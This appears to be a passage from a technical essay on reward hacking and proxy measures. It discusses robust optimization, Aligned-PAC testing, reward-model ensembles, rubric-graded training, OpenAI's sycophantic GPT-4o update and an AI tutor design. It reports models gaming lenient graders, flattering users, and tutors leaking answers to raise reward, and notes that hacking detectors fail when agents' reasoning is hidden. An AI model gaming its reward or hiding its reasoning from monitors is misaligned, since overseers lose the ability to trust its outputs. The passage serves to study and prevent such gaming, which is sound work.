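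The same caution can apply when there is only one proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy under a reference policy. Any of these could be the true reward, so they train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If m is the new policy's average proxy score, in standard deviations above the reference policy's, the improvement in true reward is at least

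r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

where χ² again measures the departure from the reference policy and the result is in standard deviations of the true reward. Suppose r = 0.8 and m = 1. If χ² is 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If χ² is 5, the result is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the policy may be worse than the one it replaces. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns in several simulated environments than with the earlier penalty. But in situations the reference policy never visits, the correlation places no limit on the true reward, and the worst case can be as bad as anyone cares to imagine. The guarantee therefore applies only to policies that stay within familiar situations.

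### Testing on requirements the system has not seen

A designer can rarely list every bad policy and check which proxies it passes. It is more practical to keep some proxies out of training and test whether the trained system passes those too. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) develops this idea into a theory called Aligned-PAC learning. Standard PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory covers when success on a sample of examples carries over to new examples. Aligned-PAC learning also covers when success on a sample of requirements carries over to new requirements.

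A requirement in this theory has three parts: a loss function, which scores how badly the system does on an example; a distribution that supplies the examples; and a threshold for acceptable average loss. The theory assumes the designer can draw requirements at random from a large family. The aim is to find the system least likely to violate a requirement drawn this way. A system gets no extra credit for doing better than a threshold, so success on one requirement can't make up for failure on another.

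Cars that learn to imitate human drivers illustrate the benefit of separate requirements. Suppose car A has an average loss of 0.10 on wide, open roads and 0.90 in hazardous situations, while car B has 0.12 and 0.10. If one situation in 1,000 is hazardous, A's overall average is about 0.101 and B's is about 0.120, so A looks better. If open roads and hazards are instead separate requirements, with maximum losses of 0.15 and 0.20, car B meets both and car A fails the hazard requirement, however rare hazards are.

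To check a trained system, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure each violation by squaring the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold. A loss of 0.5 against a threshold of 0.2 gives 0.3² = 0.09, and any loss at or below the threshold gives zero. The misalignment gap is the average violation over the whole family minus the average over the training requirements. A small gap is reassuring only if the training violations are also small, because a system that fails about equally badly everywhere has a small gap.

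Their first theorem describes how to estimate this gap. The tester draws N new requirements and tests the system on k new examples of each. The tester then makes N random draws from the training requirements and tests k new examples for each draw. The difference between the two average violations is the estimate. If all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ when

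N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε

with both rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, so

N = 8 × 4.382/0.01 = 3,505.6, rounded up to 3,506

and k = 10. The test therefore needs 3,506 new requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

An error of 0.1 is large on this scale, because a system that fails one requirement in ten as badly as possible, with a loss of 1 against a threshold of 0, has an average violation of 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples.

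The number of examples needed grows with the cube of 1/ε because each requirement needs more examples as the error ε shrinks. With too few examples, random variation looks like a violation. Suppose a car's true failure rate on some requirement is 0.5, equal to the threshold, so the true violation is zero. In a test of 10 examples, it will sometimes fail six or seven, which counts as a violation, and failing only three or four in another test doesn't offset this. With k examples per requirement, the average measured violation is 1/(8k), or 0.0125 for 10 examples. Testing more requirements doesn't reduce this bias, but testing more examples of each does.

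Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's improved estimator tests most requirements on very few examples and uses a small number of thorough tests to estimate how much bias this causes. At each level, it takes a sample of examples for one requirement and divides it in half. It then calculates a correction, which is the violation measured on the full sample minus the average of the violations measured on the two halves. This shows how much the bias changes when the sample size doubles. Adding the corrections across levels gives almost the same result as testing every requirement thoroughly. The corrections vary less at higher levels, so fewer are needed there, where each one takes more examples. The total number of examples then grows with the square of 1/ε, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from a constant factor.

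That constant is large. With the sample sizes used in the proof, the improved estimator needs about 4.05 million examples to reach an error of 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, while the simpler method needs 70,120. The improved estimator uses fewer examples only when the required error is below about 0.0015. It also needs roughly 300 times as many new requirements, which may be harder to supply than examples. Proofs often use more data than a method needs in practice, but these figures give no reason to prefer the improved estimator for a coarse check.

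A third method needs far fewer examples because it solves an easier problem. The tester draws a set of new requirements and accepts the system only if it passes every one. With 60 requirements and 35 examples of each (2,100 in total), a system that violates more than 10 percent of the family by more than 0.1 has at most a 5 percent chance of being accepted. A good system may still fail, particularly if its losses are close to the thresholds.

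All three results assume that the system was fixed before the test. If a company submits 20 bad systems, each tested on a new set of 60 requirements with a 5 percent chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 64 percent. Reusing the same 60 requirements to guide further training would turn them into training requirements.

### What the guarantee omits

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method for training a system to meet many requirements at once. It trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models failed, and picks one of the models at random for each use. Under certain assumptions, including that a single model could meet every requirement with some room to spare, the combination meets every training requirement on average, though an individual model may not. A car could therefore stay below its collision threshold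 over many trips even though one of the models it sometimes uses exceeds that threshold.

The training result also doesn't show that the combination will meet new requirements. The main question the paper leaves open is how many training requirements a system needs before success on them carries over to the rest of the family. Until someone answers it, the designer has to rely on testing after training.

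Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that the tests' guarantees cover only the family of requirements, and that no theorem shows the family represents what people want. If only 5 percent of the requirements concern fear, a car that frightens every passenger can violate all of those and still stay within a 10 percent limit on violations. A family of near-duplicate requirements can omit fear entirely. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements and look for missing ones by studying the failures of trained systems, but warn that it may have the same blind spots as the system under test.

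Shared errors make a held-out proxy less useful in the same way. Suppose the company with four comfort proxies trains on three and keeps the fourth for testing. If the errors are independent, the fourth rejects 90 percent of the bad policies that pass the other three. If all four use the same accelerometer and share the 5 percent error, the fourth rejects only about 0.3 percent of them.

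## Evidence on proxy sets under optimization

For language models, the proxies are usually other neural networks that score answers. Since 2023, researchers have trained models against several scorers or long lists of rubric items, then checked the results with a measure not used in training. These experiments test Shi and Knox's third remedy, combining diverse measures, more directly than any evidence from driving does.

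### Reward models and how to combine them

A reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers, with a record of which one a person preferred. If the two answers score r_A and r_B, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If answer B scores 1 point higher than the other answer, the reward model predicts that people will choose B 73 percent of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88 percent. The developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. It can do this by writing better answers or by finding answers that the reward model overrates.

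An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Developers can combine the scores by taking their mean, their minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Here are three invented answers scored by five reward models, with the penalty set to half the variance of the scores.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
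| B | 3.5 from each | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 8 from each | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean ranks A above B because one model gives A a very high score. The other two rules rank B higher. If C is a bad answer that all five models overrate, it wins under every rule.

### What ensembles achieved in 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the three rules. Asking people about every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. This model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train much smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data. The members differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of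 the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs the researchers also flipped a quarter of the labels, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

They applied two kinds of optimization to a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The first, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score; they used values of n up to 12,500. The second, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model itself.

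With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final true score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30 percent when labels were clean and up to about 75 percent when they were noisy. These percentages are hard to interpret because training fixes only the differences between a reward model's scores, so the scores have no natural zero. How the true score changed as n increased is better evidence. With noisy labels, it eventually fell when responses were selected by the ensemble's mean score, but not when they were selected by the minimum score or with a penalty for disagreement.

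Gaming was harder to control with PPO. The minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced it but stopped it only when Coste and colleagues also added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, stopping gaming required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers. Ensembles of four and five performed about equally well and usually did better than ensembles of three.

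This experiment treats the large reward model's scores as true quality, including any faults in them. If the large model favours long answers, for example, a small model that learns to favour them counts as correct. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained on people's preferences instead and reached a less hopeful conclusion.

They pretrained the same network five times from scratch, changing only the random seed and, with it, the sample of text the network read. They then fine-tuned each of the five networks five times on the preference data. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, so they could build some ensembles whose members differed in pretraining and others whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

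The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed much more about answers that optimization had selected. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often and tended to overrate the answers the others picked.

For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers measured how often the selected summary beat one from the original model, using a larger reward model as the judge.

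| Reward used to select summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five that differ only in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five that differ in pretraining | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining gained 4.7 points, more than twice the gain from varying only the fine-tuning. Taking the minimum score was generally worse here than the other rules for combining scores, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. Taking the minimum requires the reward models' scores to be on comparable scales, but adding any constant to all of a model's scores for a question leaves its predictions unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore pushed the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

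The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data. Its judgments also favoured the ensembles, but they showed more gaming under reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's had.

Some gaming persisted even with varied pretraining. A model trained to be helpful formatted about half its answers as lists, compared with only about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Summaries rewarded for factual accuracy instead became shorter and left out numbers, which presumably gave them fewer chances to be wrong. All the reward models in each ensemble rewarded these changes, so neither averaging their scores nor penalizing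 disagreement could prevent them.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by the way neural networks extrapolate. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model learned that preference from the same data. Training then moved the summaries far outside the range of lengths that people had judged, where the models all still favored longer ones. The differences between the models came from their random seeds, and changing the seed doesn't remove a pattern in the data.

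### Graders that give credit too easily

By 2026, much of this research had moved from reward models to rubrics graded by language models. One grader usually judges every item in a rubric, so the items share its errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model in training exploits these shared errors.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o mini as the grader, the same model Gunjal and colleagues used as a judge, and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but only to check the results.

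Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited items that all three panel members rejected. If the grader newly credits ten items of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four, the share is 40 percent. This is a cautious count because one panel member's approval is enough to clear an item.

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
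|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Although the grader agreed with the panel on 83 percent of items, the medical model increasingly learned to produce answers that the grader misjudged. By the end of training, about two thirds of its apparent new successes were false. Its reward under GPT-4o mini kept rising, while its reward from the panel levelled off. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine.

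HealthBench's clinician-written rubrics gave similar results. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the medical model's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The score was still rising when training ended, at 0.316, if GPT-OSS-120B was the grader.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items by the grader's mistake. In 36 percent, the item had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. For example, an item might require a dose of 150 mEq over four hours, and the answer might give only the dose. In 35 percent, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic.

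GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same. This suggests that another grader of the same general kind would often be lenient in the same ways. It doesn't prove that the two graders fail on the same answers, which is what matters for a set of proxies.

Researchers can study gaming more exactly by planting known biases in the grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and watch for when the model begins to exploit the biases. Because they know what the biases are, they can tell when gaming starts without relying on another judge's opinion. However, a planted bias may be simpler than the mixture of biases in an ordinary grader.

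### Rubrics that leave something out

A more accurate grader can't penalize a fault the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for such faults by asking the panel to compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. Gunjal and colleagues had not run this kind of check, though the judges on Mahmoud's panel were language models, not physicians.

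Judges with the rubric preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model on 85.8 percent of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
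| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics had many items but little variety in what they rewarded. About 90 percent of their weight was on items that an answer could satisfy by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Under 9 percent was on items that required the grader to check whether a claim was true or a fault was absent. During training, the share of inclusion items that answers satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of checking items they satisfied fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

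A model can satisfy more inclusion items by writing more, and the answers did become longer. They also contained more incorrect claims, although longer answers would contain more of them even at the same error rate. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational because they didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric. They ran each configuration only once, so the effects could be larger or smaller in another run.

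The medical results also show how a held-out proxy can mislead. HealthBench was not used in training, and the run with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving on it until the end. But HealthBench is also a rubric, with 76 percent of its weight on inclusion items, so although it could reveal a lenient grader, it was much less suited to revealing a fault common to rubrics.

Some researchers try to make the rubric harder to exploit during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of items at each step. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), this means the model never optimizes the same rubric twice. It could make the model rely less on a few badly worded items, but it can't add a missing item. *RubricArmor* tries to repair defects in the rubric before training.

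*Rubric Dropout* tracks gaming by having both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the answers every 20 steps. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge would only shift that judge's whole curve up or down, so it couldn't make one curve rise while the other falls. This is true of a constant bias, but if the stronger judge gives long answers lower scores and training makes answers longer, its scores could fall even while the answers improve. A divergence between the curves shows that at least one judge is responding to something other than quality, but not which one.

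### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

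OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the new signal had some value. But adding a useful proxy can still make a combined reward worse. Here are invented scores for two replies to somebody with a bad business plan.

| Reply | Primary reward | Predicted user rating | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the problems | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

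The candid reply scores 0.2 higher on the primary reward, but the flattering one scores 0.4 higher on the user rating. The flattering reply therefore has the higher combined score whenever the rating has more than half the weight of the primary reward, even if the primary reward itself is unchanged.

If a model had to pass every proxy, adding another could only exclude more behaviour. When the developer sums the scores instead, a new proxy can also promote behaviour that the existing ones ranked lower. Scoring each reply by its lowest proxy score doesn't help in this example, because the candid reply gets 0.5 and the flattering one gets 0.6. Requiring at least 0.7 on the primary reward would exclude the flattering reply, whatever its rating.

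OpenAI also had other measures that might have stopped the launch. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the episode, reports that offline evaluations missed the problem. Some testers found the model slightly "off", but nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. The company went ahead because A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users, were positive. The A/B tests shared a weakness with the new reward, since both relied on how users reacted at the time. The testers' impressions were a more independent measure. OpenAI calls this kind of testing "vibe checks" and describes it as a way to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss (quoted in Willison, 2025).

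OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would better measure what users want, but the data arrive late, which brings back the difficulties of upstream variables. The episode is also weaker evidence than an experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and its published account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

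### Detecting gaming automatically

Comparing a proxy with an independent measure can also warn of reward hacking. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors and tested them on video games, simulated robots and other small tasks. One flags an episode when the ratio of proxy reward to true reward departs from its normal range. Another detects a fall in the correlation between the two. Others detect unusual rewards or actions.

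Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged that 21.3 percent involved gaming. Measured against their labels, the combined detector caught 81.7 percent of the gaming (its recall), and 78.4 percent of its alarms were correct (its precision). If those rates applied to the whole labelled set, the detector would catch about 375 of 459 cases and raise about 103 false alarms.

Precision would be much lower where gaming is rare. The same figures imply a false alarm on about 6 percent of honest episodes. If 100 of 10,000 episodes involved gaming, the detector would catch about 82 of them and raise about 600 false alarms, so only 12 percent of its alarms would be correct.

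The comparison also requires a true objective. Shihab and colleagues asked five experts to agree on one for each environment, such as energy efficiency for a simulated robot. This is reasonable for a test, but a designer who could calculate the true objective throughout training could train on it directly. The method is more useful when measuring the true objective takes so many resources that the designer can do it only occasionally.

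The same paper reports tests of several ways to prevent gaming. Rewards with multiple objectives reduced the frequency of gaming by 41.3 percent and performance by 6.8 percent. In a separate experiment, more complex reward functions led to slightly more gaming, while rewards closer to the true objective led to much less. Adding terms therefore seems to help only if they bring the reward closer to what the designer wants.

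Automatic tests of computer tasks raise a different problem, because an agent can tamper with the test or find the expected answer. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network to detect such gaming in records of agents working at a command line. They counted a record as gaming if an exploit caused the task's automatic check to give a reward. The network detected 83 percent of these cases and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others.

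Most of the detector's success depended on reading the agent's written reasoning. When the researchers removed that text and left only the commands and their output, the detection rate fell to 8.5 percent. A network trained without the reasoning from the start caught 23 percent. Large language model judges also did worse without it, falling from 62 to 44 percent on the benchmark's own data. An agent's explanation is thus a useful proxy for its intentions, but it would stop being one if the agent learned during training to leave out the revealing parts. The agents in this dataset also cheated because they were instructed to, and gaming that develops during training may be harder to recognize.

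Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write ten answers to each question, and compare how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. In all four main runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's reward, so a developer with a weak grader could use it to decide when to stop training. But it can't detect an item missing from the rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B, it kept improving to the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

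### How much each extra grader adds

Using several graders can cost several times as much as using one, and correlated errors limit the benefit, as the formula for averaged proxies showed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses the same relation as an effective number of graders, which is the number of independent graders that would be equally reliable. In its tests with real reward models, four graders were only as reliable as about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of graders would be only as reliable as 1.8 independent ones.

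The effective number of graders also limits how many answers a developer can search. When errors follow a normal distribution, the largest error among K answers grows roughly with the square root of log K. Suppose a developer accepts the expected error from letting one grader choose among 32 answers. With four graders whose effective number is 1.5, the developer can search 32^1.5, or about 181, answers before the expected error is as large. Four independent graders would allow 32⁴, or more than a million.

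Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot recognize a shared error from the scores without outside information or further assumptions. If four graders each give an answer 8 points, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 6 with every grader 2 points too generous. The scores and any measure of disagreement calculated from them are the same in both cases.

They also ran a test on school mathematics problems, using the known answers as an outside standard. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and about 3 percent of the solutions were correct. Five reward models then chose one solution for each of 120 test problems.

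| Method of choosing | Correct solutions chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| Mean of five | 10.0% |
| Minimum of five | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Perfect choice | 36.7% |

On average, all five together chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than one alone. The differences between the ways of combining them were too small to distinguish from chance. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) likewise found that different ways of combining reward models performed similarly when developers repeatedly collected preferences and retrained the model. Larger reward models gained more from being combined, but the paper recommends choosing a method mainly by how much computation it needs.

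The mathematics test has an answer key, which most tasks lack. Afrin and Shihab also compared the scores of two judges they had kept out of every ensemble. The rank correlation was 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended questions, where the judges tended to rank the answers in opposite orders. A study that uses one such judge as its independent measure could therefore reach a different conclusion with another.

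Diversity has helped most where the graders' mistakes came from chance, such as noisy labels or different random seeds. The better answer won a few percentage points more often, and about four or five graders were enough for most of that gain. Diversity stopped helping where every grader had learned the same preference, or where the rubric had no item for the fault. In the rubric experiments, improving the grader made a larger difference. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced wrongly credited items about sevenfold. None of these experiments trained a model on a rubric with a varied panel of graders and then had people judge the answers, which would be the most direct test of Shi and Knox's advice.

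## Using the three remedies on one task

Suppose a company is building an AI tutor for schools, and the objective is that pupils understand fractions. We can treat this objective as fundamental when designing the tutor, even though a school might want it only so that its pupils can go on to algebra. No test measures understanding as a whole, the most informative results arrive months after the lessons, and a tutor can raise test scores without teaching anything. The design therefore needs all three remedies, and applying one can create problems that require the others.

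### Splitting understanding into parts

The designer asks teachers what they mean by understanding fractions. They say that a pupil who understands fractions can solve problems unlike those in the lessons, can explain why a method works, and can still do both six months later. The company can measure each part by setting problems in an unfamiliar form, having a grader score written explanations against a rubric, and repeating both tests after six months.

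The list is probably incomplete, judging by how much people left out in Bond and colleagues' experiments. It might omit whether pupils still want to do mathematics. The designer can ask the teachers whether they would accept perfect scores from pupils who now hate the subject, and add an item if they say no.

Splitting has made the objective measurable but introduced a delay. A teacher could have given one vague rating of a pupil's understanding at the end of the lesson, whereas the retention test comes six months later. If each round of training depends on that test, the tutor gets two rounds of feedback a year. The split measures are also narrower, which makes them easier to game. A rubric might give credit for writing that the pieces must be the same size before you can add them, and a pupil can memorize that sentence without understanding it.

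### Replacing six months with one day

The company substitutes a measure further upstream, namely what the pupil can recall the day after the lesson. Even this measure requires real pupils. Researchers often train AI tutors on a simulated pupil, which is itself a language model. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) describes a system in which the simulated pupil's only memory of the lesson is the text of the conversation, so it can't forget anything overnight.

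Substituting next-day recall for six-month retention works only if the tutor's choices affect retention solely by changing recall, and a given increase in recall improves retention by the same amount however the tutor achieves it. Past records may overstate that amount, because keen pupils may both recall more the next day and revise on their own afterwards.

Research on the timing of practice casts doubt on the claim. According to *Students' Perceptions of Effective Math Learning Strategies*, students typically do better on a final test if they spread problems of one kind, such as adding fractions, over a longer period, even when the number of problems and the delay before the test are the same. *Distributed Practice* describes experiments in which college students who practised permutation problems in two sessions a week apart did better, both one week and four weeks after practice, than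 those who practised in one session. These comparisons don't refute the claim, because they don't match students by their next-day scores. But they suggest that a tutor could produce good recall the next day by having a pupil cram, yet leave the pupil remembering little in six months.

The length of the delay also matters. *The role of executive function abilities in interleaved vs. blocked learning* describes an experiment in which undergraduates learned to calculate the volumes of four solids. Students who practised one solid at a time solved more problems correctly that day, but students who mixed the solids did better a week later, by 1.34 standard deviations. A tutor rewarded for same-day scores would have learned to assign one solid at a time, the method with worse results after a week.

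A delay of one day may be enough to avoid that mistake. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning* cites a mathematics experiment in which mixed practice was better after both one day and 30 days, and its advantage did not differ significantly between the two delays. *What you learn is more than what you see*, describing what appears to be the same experiment, reports a numerically larger advantage after 30 days. Next-day scores would have ranked these two methods correctly, though they might have understated the gap. But 30 days is well short of six months, and a tutor in training will try methods that no researcher has compared.

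The company can now observe its measure in time, but the measure is easier to game. A pupil who has repeated "three quarters plus one sixth is eleven twelfths" twenty times will probably get that item right tomorrow, though not in six months. The earlier test also removes the tutor's reason to do anything whose benefit comes later. Macina and colleagues trained their tutors on conversations about a single problem. This training removed the tutors' habit of gradually withdrawing support, for instance by assigning independent work, because the benefit would come only after the conversation ended.

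### Adding measures with different weaknesses

The designer next looks for measures that the same trick can't raise together.

| Measure | Easy way to do well without teaching | Measure likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Next-day recall of taught problems | Drill the answers | New problems |
| New problems | Teach tricks for the usual question types | Explanations |
| Explanations | Dictate a model answer to memorize | New problems |
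| Not giving away answers | Refuse all help | Any of the test scores |

The choice of measures matters a great deal, as experiments with simulated pupils show. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded a tutor for how often the pupil could solve a problem after discussing it. The pupil's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5 percent of conversations.

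Macina and colleagues changed the test. Their simulated pupil has to solve a variant of the problem, with different numbers or a new story, and the tutor's side of the conversation is hidden from it. Only what the pupil wrote during the lesson can help. Suppose the pupil solves the variant in 4 of 16 attempts without a lesson and in 10 of 16 after one. The basic reward is the share of the possible improvement that the tutor achieved:

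(0.625 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.5

A judge model also checks that everything the tutor said was correct and that the tutor didn't give the pupil the solution. A conversation that fails either check gets a fixed penalty, however much the pupil learned.

Without these checks, the tutor gave away the solution in 61 percent of conversations, and the pupil's measured gain was the same. Giving away answers no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, and Macina and colleagues write that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". The designer therefore needs a measure that gets worse when the tutor uses such a trick.

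Both experiments give more evidence about the tutor's behaviour than about children's learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that in such training the judge or the simulated learner is part of the method and "not a neutral instrument".

Adding measures brings back the other two shortcomings. The tutor largely controls which problems the pupil has already seen, and so which ones are new. The company has to keep writing new kinds of problem, or the tutor can learn the patterns and teach to them. The delay also returns, because the six-month test would be the best check on the other measures but is the only one whose results come too late to use in training. Drilled answers and memorized explanations are unlikely to last that long.

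### Redundant measures can reveal gaming

The designer can now use Shi and Knox's selection algorithm to find the cheapest set of measures that covers the rest. Suppose the designer draws arrows from next-day recall to new problems, explanations and six-month retention, because pupils can only use what they remember. Recall is then the only parent of the other three. If recall is also the cheapest measure, the algorithm selects only recall and drops every measure that could have revealed drilling.

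The coverage rule in Shi and Knox's algorithm works here as long as the tutor raises recall by teaching. If the tutor drills pupils instead, they remember more answers but do no better on new problems.

The designer could correct the graph by separating memory of answers from memory of methods and drawing the arrows only from methods. The algorithm would then no longer choose recall of answers on its own. But the designer would have to foresee drilling to do this, and diverse measures are most valuable against tricks that nobody has foreseen.

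A better reply is to train on the selected measures and keep the discarded ones as held-out proxies. For example, *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics* compared students whose homework mixed several topics with students who practised one topic at a time. The students with mixed homework did not score better on it, but on surprise tests with novel problems their median score was 50 percent higher in the first half of the course and 125 percent higher in the second. A company that looked only at homework scores would have kept the worse method because it had no held-out test to reveal the difference.

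Held-out tests cost money, which the selection step was meant to save, but the company can limit the cost by testing only a sample of pupils. Suppose a new version of the tutor reduces the share of pupils who solve a new problem from 60 to 50 percent. If the company randomly assigns 400 pupils to each version, it will detect the drop about four times in five at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting the drop doesn't by itself improve the tutor. And once the company uses the results to choose between versions, it needs another independent test, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out.

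### A sum lets one measure offset another

Shi and Knox add the measures together, but diverse measures protect against gaming only if the tutor has to do well on all of them. With the reward that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used, a high score on one measure can make up for failing another. The reward is the pupil's success rate after the lesson, minus a penalty, λ, if any judge rejects the conversation, for example because the tutor gave away the answer. With λ = 0.5, a conversation that leaks the answer and leaves the pupil with a 95 percent success rate earns 0.45, while a lesson that no judge rejects but that leaves the pupil with a 40 percent success rate earns only 0.40.

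They also tried a gate that gives any rejected conversation −1, so the honest lesson always earns more. Here are their results for several versions, some of which let the tutor plan privately before speaking.

| Reward | Rise in success rate | Leaked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| Penalty of 1.5, with planning | 17.0 points | 7.4% |
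| Gate | 12.6 points | 5.3% |
| Gate, with planning | 20.5 points | 6.9% |

Without planning, the tutor trained with the gate leaked about as rarely as the one trained with the large penalty, but the pupil improved less. This may be because training compares eight conversations about the same problem. If all eight fail the gate, they all score −1, so training can't favor the best one. With planning, the gate did better than the penalty, so these results don't show that gates generally reduce the pupil's improvement more than penalties do. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since raising the penalty from 0.75 to 1.0, which should reduce leaks, increased them from 10.6 to 18.4 percent.

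Macina and colleagues chose a test on which leaking doesn't help, so the gate doesn't have to counteract an incentive to leak. The same settings worked for tutors with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

Thresholds can also fit into Shi and Knox's formula, because its variables can contain nonlinear relationships. The designer can define a variable that equals 1 if a pupil passes every test and 0 otherwise, and give it a weight larger than the most the other terms could add. But somebody has to choose the pass marks, and a tutor that can't yet get a pupil to pass every test learns nothing from this variable.

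### Upstream measures often reward the means

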